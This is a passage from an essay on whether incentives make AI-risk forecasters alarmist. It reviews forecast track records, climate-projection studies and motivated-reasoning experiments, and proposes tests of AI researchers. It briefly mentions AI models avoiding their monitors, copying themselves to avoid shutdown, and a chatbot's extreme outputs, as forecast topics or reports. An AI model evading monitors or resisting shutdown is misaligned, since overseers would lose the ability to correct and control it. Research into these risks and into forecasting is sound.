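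Later forecasts of AI progress show a similar ranking. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had been the most over-cautious and AI experts less so, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. Leaders benefit when investors expect rapid progress, so their error is in the direction of that incentive. But the error concerns the speed of AI progress, and a leader who exaggerates that doesn't necessarily exaggerate AI's dangers.

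The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted such progress in July 2025, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called it "pure fantasy". The incentive theory fits his error too, because he has a reputation as a sceptic to protect. But this is a single remark, and it is no better as evidence than Hinton's remark about radiologists.

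Todd has a stake of his own, because he co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk. He also chose which forecasts to review, though many come from LEAP, which recorded participants' answers before the outcomes were known. He reports his own errors too. In three of his five formal LEAP forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

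In April and May 2026, LEAP participants predicted what METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the best AI can complete 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so all three medians will probably be too low. Experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same answer, so professional stake probably had little effect on this forecast.

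### Forecasters who were already worried

Few of these participants work in AI safety. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest began a survey of people much closer to the group the critics have in mind. Its 421 respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results.

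| Measure | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Very small |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | Very small |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
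| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | Too slow |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |

If worried people tended to overestimate the speed of AI progress, these respondents should have overshot repeatedly, but they clearly did so on only one of the six measures. The revenue error arose partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that even if they had started from the right figure and tripled it over a year, they would have reached only about $19 billion.

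The survey had no unworried group answering the same questions, but FrontierMath allows a rough comparison. In August 2025, Todd, who was more bullish than most LEAP participants, predicted there that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026. Several months earlier, the survey's worried respondents had predicted 40% for the end of 2025, which was within a point of the actual score. Survey respondents who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

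In August 2021, before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story describing each of the next five years. He went through it with an interviewer in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had correctly expected chatbots to give way to systems that reason for longer before answering, and then to AI agents and assistants. He underestimated chatbot use, expecting hundreds of millions of users by 2026, when the number had already passed a billion. But he expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did, and the chip shortage to ease in 2024, when it got worse.

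His essay is impressive, but it is well known largely because so much of it came true. A fair test of worried forecasters would also need to include other people's predictions from 2021 that nobody now reviews.

*AI 2027*, his group's scenario, is a better test because it was famous before anyone could check its predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. AI had scored 74.5% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario, although OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. In August 2026 the group raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace.

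Progress was therefore slower than in the scenario, but the scenario was faster than the team expected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, readers could treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning the team saw roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. Kokotajlo's median was a year later. If the scenario's two or two and a half years of events took an extra year, they would unfold at about 70% of the original speed. By the August grade, progress was at or slightly ahead of Kokotajlo's median, and well ahead of the medians of colleagues who expected the same events in the 2030s.

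The grades depend on choices the group made. Seven of the 15 predictions it scored in February concerned computing power, so it averaged by category to keep them from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given 75%. For the August grade, the group dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the disappointments. Dropping them may explain some of the improvement since February. The group explained both choices and published its figures, so outsiders can recalculate the result.

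### Forecasts about harm

Someone can forecast the speed of AI progress well and still be wrong about catastrophe. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The 38 resolved questions measure skill only roughly, so the analysis could have missed a weak correlation. But nobody can currently use these scores to show that either the worried or the unworried participants are right about extinction.

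The absence of a catastrophe so far is also very weak evidence for or against most estimates. Suppose Ana spreads her 30% evenly over the 75 years to 2100, or about 0.5% a year. She would then give three safe years a probability of 98.6%. Someone who spreads a 1% risk over the same period would give them 99.96%. Three safe years are only about 1.4% more probable on the second view, a likelihood ratio of 1.014.

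Forecasts of lesser harms, or of steps towards them, are therefore more useful, though few have come due. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI's official ratings of its models' dangerous abilities would rise during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would go from low to medium, 65% that the rating for acting autonomously would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would go from medium to high. All three happened. (OpenAI abolished a fourth category, persuasion, before the question came due.)

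The errors are −0.40, −0.35 and −0.70, for an average of −0.48. These worried forecasters set their probabilities too low, mostly because they doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with a weapon. The result could still be chance, since all three events would happen about 12% of the time if the probabilities were right and the events independent. The ratings also describe what a model could help someone do, not whether anyone has been hurt.

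*AI 2027* made some reassuring predictions that have fared badly. It said that by late 2025, AI systems in ordinary use would no longer misbehave as dramatically as some chatbots had in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project lists this as a possible counterexample, since users had provoked some of the behaviour. The scenario also predicted that by mid-2026 the leading company would be protected against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The group now thinks Anthropic and OpenAI don't meet that standard, because they are not yet secure against AI agents.

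Other predictions were too dire. In the 2021 essay, Kokotajlo described a flood of AI propaganda and censorship that would split Americans into groups using entirely separate technology by 2026. He told Collier that he basically got this wrong, though he remains unsure how much hidden influence AI has. *AI 2027* predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group has seen no sign of this. Kokotajlo's essay correctly predicted the fight between the United States and China over chips but placed it in 2024, two years later than it happened.

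The forecast of public concern shows why the scorer has to define in advance what counts as alarmism. AI Digest's respondents expected more than three times as many Americans to name technology as the top problem as actually did. *AI 2027* made a similar mistake, which its writers call their biggest predictive error. A scorer could attribute this to alarmism, or to the vanity of people who think everyone shares their interest. A scorer could also count it as an error toward reassurance, because several worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project lowered their risk estimates when they saw that the public had begun to pay attention.

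The record on harm can't show whether worried forecasters are biased, because it contains so few independent forecasts, with errors in both directions. The record on the speed of AI progress is larger, and there worried forecasters have mostly been about right or have predicted slower progress than occurred.

### Did funding make climate scientists alarmist?

Climate science has a longer record of checked predictions, and its critics likewise allege that scientists exaggerate warming to attract attention and research money. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues compared later measurements with the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments. They concluded that scientists had tended to underestimate the changes.

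Sea level was the clearest underestimate. In its 2001 report, the IPCC projected an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank faster than the models had implied. Temperature forecasts were more accurate, and the IPCC's first report had overestimated both warming and sea-level rise.

Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They suggest that scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for a frightening conclusion than for a dull one. One of their examples is the IPCC's 2007 report. New observations had shown that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than scientists could explain with their models. Because the science was unsettled, the IPCC left any future acceleration of the ice out of its projection of 18 to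 59 centimetres of sea level rise by 2100. Some scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres.

Fear of ridicule may reinforce the habit. In 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, described strategic understatement, the opposite of what the critics allege. He told the researchers that scientists' best guesses about climate change were often worse than what they had put in the IPCC's reports.

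The finding is contested. Brysse and colleagues relied on a small number of earlier reviews, some of which used the same data. They also acknowledge that predictions may lag behind because of how the climate responds, which would produce the pattern without any bias. Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* restates the conclusion using later work, but two of its writers were on the original team. Climate scientists objected when a New York Times opinion article made a stronger claim of this kind. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, one of them, Alexis Berg of Harvard, replied that projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

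A more systematic study found that past climate projections did not lean towards too much or too little warming. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), searched the literature for early projections of global temperature that met fixed criteria, and added those from the IPCC's reports. Of the 17 projections in their main analysis, ten were consistent with the warming that followed, four were too warm and three were too cool. Three of the seven misses came from different scenarios in a single 1988 paper, so the misses were not all independent.

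The two studies are compatible, since Hausfather and colleagues looked only at temperature, where Brysse and colleagues also found little bias. Neither supports the expectation that funding makes scientists alarmist. That should make people slower to assume the same of AI safety researchers, but the fields differ. IPCC authors must agree on a text with many colleagues, which tends to remove extreme views. AI safety researchers often publish their estimates alone, on blogs and podcasts, where they may face fewer consequences for a dramatic number.

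Hausfather and colleagues also separated errors in how climate models simulate the planet's response to greenhouse gases from errors in the emissions people assumed when running them. After the researchers adjusted for the emissions errors, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations.

Forecasts of harm from AI need similar treatment, because the harm depends on what companies and governments do. Suppose a researcher predicts in 2026 that AI will help someone carry out a biological attack by 2028, and developers then add safeguards that prevent it. The researcher may have been right about the danger and wrong only about the response. But anyone whose alarming prediction fails could offer this excuse, so it should count only if the researcher gave separate probabilities in 2026 of an attack with and without the safeguards.

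## Experiments that separate motive from evidence

People who work on AI safety differ from others in their incentives, and also in what they have read, whom they know and what they believed before they entered the field. No survey can record all of these differences.

An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly giving each participant a reason to want one conclusion or its opposite, and showing everyone the same evidence. Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, so if their beliefs differ by more than chance would produce, the motive caused the difference. Experimenters who can't change people's motives can instead randomise which version of a message people receive, where neither version contains information about the question, because only someone with a motive should care which one they get.

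### News that tells an unbiased person nothing

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) used uninformative news to detect political motives. In one question, Thaler told participants that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked them for the rate in 2016. He expected Republicans to prefer a high answer and Democrats a low one.

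1. Rosa gives her median belief, the number she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. She says 60.
2. A computer picks one of two sources at random and doesn't tell her which. Messages from True News are always true, and messages from Fake News are always false.
3. She reads the message, which says that the answer is greater than 60.
4. She states the probability that the message came from True News.

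True News would send this message if the answer were above 60, and Fake News would send it if the answer were below 60. Rosa has just said that these are equally likely, so for her:

likelihood ratio = P(answer above 60) ÷ P(answer below 60) = 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1

The message should therefore not change her opinion of the source, and neither should a "less than 60" message. If people in Rosa's position trust "greater" messages more than "less" messages, their earlier beliefs can't explain the difference, because Thaler built each message around the participant's own guess. This avoids the usual problem with real news, where motivated people and accurate people with different starting beliefs can react the same way.

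Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 and analysed responses from 987 Americans who had passed his attention checks. Participants answered questions on nine political topics, including crime, climate change and gun laws, and one question about their own performance. Honest answers gave them the best chance of a $10 bonus, but they still rated messages that favoured their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The gap was larger for strong partisans than for moderates. Ratings of messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell between the two. The gap was clear on eight of the nine political topics, and a replication a year later confirmed the main results.

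Some participants may have been cheering for their party rather than reporting their beliefs. To check this, Thaler asked half of the participants for a second guess after the message. They followed messages that favoured their party more often than other messages, which is hard to explain as cheering if their first guesses already reflected it.

On political topics, people also trusted Fake News about six points more than True News. Their first guesses tended to err in the direction they preferred, and the false messages pointed them further that way. This is indirect evidence that motives had shaped their beliefs before the experiment began, an influence that Little and Nunnari consider nearly impossible to detect.

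A nine-point lean is modest, but it could add up. Someone who started at 50% and leaned equally both ways would rate welcome messages about 54.5% likely to be true and unwelcome ones about 45.5%. A probability of 54.5% is odds of 1.2 to 1, so the motive has the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If a motive distorted Ana's reading of AI news by that much each time, seven or eight items would raise her estimate from 10% to 30%. Thaler's experiment doesn't show that distortions accumulate like this outside the laboratory, where people also see informative news that can correct them.

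### Which motives matter

One explanation for low risk estimates is that catastrophe is unpleasant to think about. Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested whether people trust a message more because it would make them happier. More than 1,500 people answered questions on subjects such as infant mortality and survival from childhood leukaemia. They rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7, so any preference for good news must have been small. In the same research, people favoured news that supported their political party by 5.3 points and news that flattered their own performance by 8.5 points.

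If this carries over to AI, people's identity and pride are more likely to bias their estimates than a wish for comfort. However, the good news Thaler tested was about other people, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the person making the estimate. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 1,714 people in which some visual patterns could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. Participants were worse at recognising the patterns that threatened them. The wish for comfort may therefore bias people when the danger is personal.

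### People who receive a side to argue

Safety advocates and company spokespeople both try to persuade others, and experimenters can assign that task at random. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, divided 98 business students into pairs of plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a judge had awarded based on them. An accurate guess earned money or points towards their grade. The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs who received no special instructions, plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 more than defendants'.

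The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, and their gap was only $4,676, which could easily be due to chance. In the team's earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because people expected their opponents to have it but not themselves. Accusing AI researchers of bias is therefore unlikely to correct it, but asking them to write down the best reasons their estimate might be wrong could help.

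The bias seems to enter while people weigh the evidence. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute it to selective evaluation of information. In a 1995 experiment by their group, pairs who learned their roles before reading the case settled less often than pairs who learned them afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated that experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found a much smaller effect in the same direction, and one of their analyses favoured no effect at all. The size of the original effect is therefore a poor basis for predicting how large the bias would be among AI researchers.

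A larger study, *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers assigned debaters a side at random and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the researchers asked them how likely certain factual statements were to be true, and how likely one side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms.

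The two sides had given the same answers to factual questions at the start of the tournament. After preparing, they differed by about seven percentage points on the facts and six on which side would win in other debates. Each side had moved by about half of the factual gap. Hearing the opposing arguments for an hour did not change either gap by a statistically significant amount, and most of the factual gap remained the next day. Among more experienced debaters, the factual gap was about half as large, but the gap in confidence about who would win was no smaller.

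Schwardmann and colleagues also varied the prize for an accurate answer, from €5 to €50. The gap on the facts stayed at about eight points. The gap in confidence fell from nine points to five, but this could have been due to chance. The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies. Moving an estimate a few points in 15 minutes is still impressive, especially since participants knew their sides had been assigned at random.

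The debaters might have believed their own side only because preparing their case left them remembering more arguments for it. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) tested for bias without having participants prepare a case. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price. Students in the role of farmers earned more if the price was high, and those in the role of bakers earned more if it was low. On average, farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, in a market where prices could range from £4,000 to £16,000. Raising the maximum reward for accuracy from £1 to £5 did not reduce the gap. The gap was more than twice as large for the charts that students found hardest to predict, which is worrying for a subject as uncertain as AI risk.

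Engelmann and colleagues found that larger rewards for accuracy reduced wishful thinking only when extra effort could make the evidence clearer. Reading a test report more carefully can resolve some questions about AI, but it cannot remove most of the uncertainty about extinction.

The farmers' incentives resemble those of AI company employees with shares, who get richer if AI goes well. The debaters are a closer match for safety researchers, who benefit if other people believe a catastrophe is likely but would not benefit from the catastrophe itself. The debating experiment is also relevant to Ng's charge against companies that profit from alarm, because that charge concerns persuasion too.

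### An experiment on AI researchers

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people a stake in AI risk or tested AI researchers with Thaler's method. A study could start with 200 people in each of three groups: staff of grant-funded safety organisations, AI company employees who hold shares and don't work on safety, and researchers who follow the subject but receive money from neither source.

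Each person would answer 12 questions with numerical answers, where it is clear whether a higher or lower number is more alarming. One might ask in what percentage of trials a model tried to avoid its monitors, and another how many of 100 novices completed a laboratory task with AI's help. The answers should come from test results that haven't been published yet, so nobody can look them up. Company employees shouldn't get questions about their employer's models. A safety researcher and a sceptic would agree beforehand on which direction counts as alarming, and a few neutral questions would provide a check.

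Participants would then follow Thaler's steps, with an added check that their first guess is their real median. A safety researcher who wants to sound sober might give a guess below their median. They would then have good reason to trust a message saying that the truth is worse than their guess, and an analyst would mistake that trust for a sign of motive. Before showing the message, the experimenters should ask whether the participant would rather win a prize if the answer is above the guess or below it. Anyone with a preference hasn't given their median and should revise the guess.

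The result for each group is its lean:

lean = average trust in "worse than you guessed" − average trust in "better than you guessed"

| Group | Lean if incentives shape beliefs | Lean if people follow the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Positive | About zero |
| Company staff with shares | Negative | About zero |
| Unaffiliated researchers | Between the other two | About zero |

A critic who thinks companies profit from alarm would have to predict a positive lean for company staff instead. The experimenters should register all these predictions publicly before collecting any answers.

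If the answers vary as much as Thaler's did, the difference between two groups' leans would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about three points either way. Both sides could agree in advance that the smallest difference that matters is five points, roughly half the political lean Thaler found.

If the safety staff lean seven points further towards alarm than the unaffiliated researchers, the interval runs from four to ten, which counts against the view that safety researchers only follow the evidence. If the difference is one point, the interval runs from minus two to four, and the critic's claim of a sizeable bias fails. A difference of four points would show some bias but leave its size open. The same thresholds apply to company staff in the opposite direction, so if they lean seven points further towards reassurance than the unaffiliated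 researchers, that counts against trusting the companies' low estimates.

This part of the experiment randomly assigns news to participants but not jobs, so a lean among safety staff could come from convictions they held before they took the job. The experimenters should therefore also assign a motive at random. They could ask each of the 200 unaffiliated researchers to write a short brief for a policymaker, with a coin toss deciding whether it argues that AI is more or less dangerous than most experts think. The most persuasive brief on each side would win $1,000. The researchers would learn their side, read a common packet of evidence, and then answer six new questions, with payment for accuracy.

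This experiment would reliably detect a gap of about four points between the sides, judging by the variation among the debaters. A gap of seven would show that arguing for a position can quickly change the beliefs of people who know the field. If there were no gap, the critic would need to explain why a job that involves the same kind of arguing would change beliefs. The critic could reasonably answer that careers last much longer than an afternoon. A null result would therefore be weaker evidence against motivated belief than a clear gap would be for it.

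The approval of colleagues may matter more than pay, and Merola has randomised something similar. He told participants, at random, that their earlier answers were like or unlike most other people's. They then received imperfect signals about unemployment and the government deficit, and earned money for accurate beliefs. Experimenters could adapt this to a workshop for newcomers to AI safety by telling people at random how well they fitted in, then measuring their reactions to alarming and reassuring results. Merola's method requires deception, which he explained to participants afterwards. Experimenters could avoid deceiving people by giving each newcomer a true comparison with a randomly chosen subgroup.

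### Do people say what they believe?

Thaler's method detects motivated belief, but it would miss people who privately hold a moderate view and exaggerate it in interviews. To detect this strategic overstatement, researchers could recruit safety researchers willing to give a risk estimate either anonymously or under their own names, then randomly assign each person to one condition. If the named group averaged 30% and the anonymous group 22%, the eight-point gap would directly measure overstatement. If estimates vary as much as those in the leaders' survey, detecting a gap that size would take about 145 people in each condition. The experiment should also be run with company executives, because Coxon claims that they tone down their fears in public.

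Experiments can also vary who will see the estimate. A researcher trying to please a donor should give a higher number when a donor will see it than when a university hiring committee will. Concern for reputation can push forecasts towards the consensus, if people fear being wrong alone, or away from it, if they hope to be the only one who was right. *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) found that economic forecasters published more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became established. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) reports contrary results from a different survey and attributes the conflict to a difference in method. Such differences are a good reason to vary the audience within one survey instead of comparing two. *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, by Todesco, describes an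 experiment by Ottaviani, Nunnari and Meloso which also found that concern for reputation can lead experts to manipulate information.

Existing surveys provide some evidence about AI forecasters. The medians of 25% among safety leaders and 5% among ESPAI's researchers both come from anonymous answers, so a wish to look good in public can't explain them. Respondents may still have exaggerated to influence the published average. Some people may also understate the risk in public, as Hinton said he had.

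Paying for accuracy can also help separate exaggeration from sincere belief, as long as the question has a checkable answer. Someone who exaggerates on purpose knows the better answer and should give it if the reward is large enough. As Schwardmann and colleagues note, Bullock and colleagues found that such payments reduced the gap between partisans' survey answers, which suggests that some of the gap was insincere. The debaters' gap on the facts persisted when the reward was increased tenfold, so they probably believed their answers. If safety staff gave more alarming answers than other researchers to the 12 questions only when they weren't paid for accuracy, the most likely explanation would be overstatement or carelessness.

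### Bets on the end of the world

A bet is normally a good test of sincerity, but nobody can collect the winnings after human extinction, so if Ana refuses to bet on extinction, we learn nothing about her estimate.

The usual way round this is to pay the worried person first. Ben gives Ana $100 today, and she repays a larger sum in ten years if humanity still exists. This is really a loan that extinction would cancel. If Ana could otherwise borrow at 5% a year and puts the chance of extinction within those ten years at *p*, the most she should agree to repay is:

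repayment = $100 × 1.05¹⁰ ÷ (1 − p)

With no risk of extinction, that is about $163. With a 10% risk it is $181, an interest rate of 6.1%. A 10% risk therefore raises the rate by only about one percentage point, which is less than the ordinary differences between the interest rates people pay. Someone who gives extinction a 50% chance within ten years should accept a rate of about 12.5%, so such loans can test only the most extreme estimates. Ben also has to trust Ana to repay, and doubts about repayment could stop him from making the bet even if they disagree sharply about AI.

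Retirement saving is weak evidence of whether people believe their stated AI risk estimates, though critics sometimes ask about it. A 30% chance of dying before retirement reduces the expected value of a pension by 30%, but it leaves a 70% chance of needing one. AI could also make savings unnecessary by making everyone rich, or more valuable by raising the return on investments. Having a pension therefore doesn't make a safety researcher a hypocrite, and the lack of one may only reflect low pay. It would be more informative to track whether a panel's members change their saving and other long-term plans when their stated risk estimates rise, for instance from 10% to 60%. Comparing them with people of similar age and income would remove some of the other influences.

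A large sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than a small one. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose most of his wealth is more persuasive than a $100 loan could be, but few people ever face such a choice.

### Rewards that people can collect

People can bet on survivable events that would change their risk estimates, so that the winners can be paid. One good candidate is the Forecasting Research Institute's question about whether AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, which resolves by 2030. If Ana says such a result is 80% likely but will bet only at odds that imply 40%, the gap needs an explanation. She might dislike risk or be short of money, so experimenters should pay her for accuracy instead of asking her to stake her own savings.

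When a question can't be resolved in time, researchers can pay people to predict another panel's answer. Two panels of similar people study the same evidence separately, and each member earns more the closer their estimate is to the other panel's median. Since nobody can see the other panel's answers, a member's best strategy is often to work out what a careful person would conclude from the evidence. The organisers can pay everyone as soon as both panels finish, even if the question is about extinction in 2100. LEAP already asks its members a related question about AI progress, in which they forecast which description their own panel will choose in 2030.

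The method rewards agreement, even when the agreed answer is wrong. A member who has noticed something everyone else missed earns more by ignoring it, and two panels might both settle on a familiar number such as 5%. If both panels came from the safety field, they would earn money by reproducing its consensus, including any part that came from incentives.

A mixed version would test the charge better. Safety staff and company staff would both predict the median estimate of a panel of unaffiliated researchers who had spent several weeks on the evidence. Suppose Ana puts the risk at 30% but, with money at stake, predicts that the panel's median will be 12%. She may be exaggerating, or she may sincerely believe that the panel will overlook something. Before the panel meets, the experimenters should ask her what she thinks it will overlook, then give her answer to a random half of its members.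 If their estimates rise towards 30%, Ana probably had an argument that other people find convincing. If they don't, her estimate depends on something she could not convey to well-informed people with no stake in the answer.
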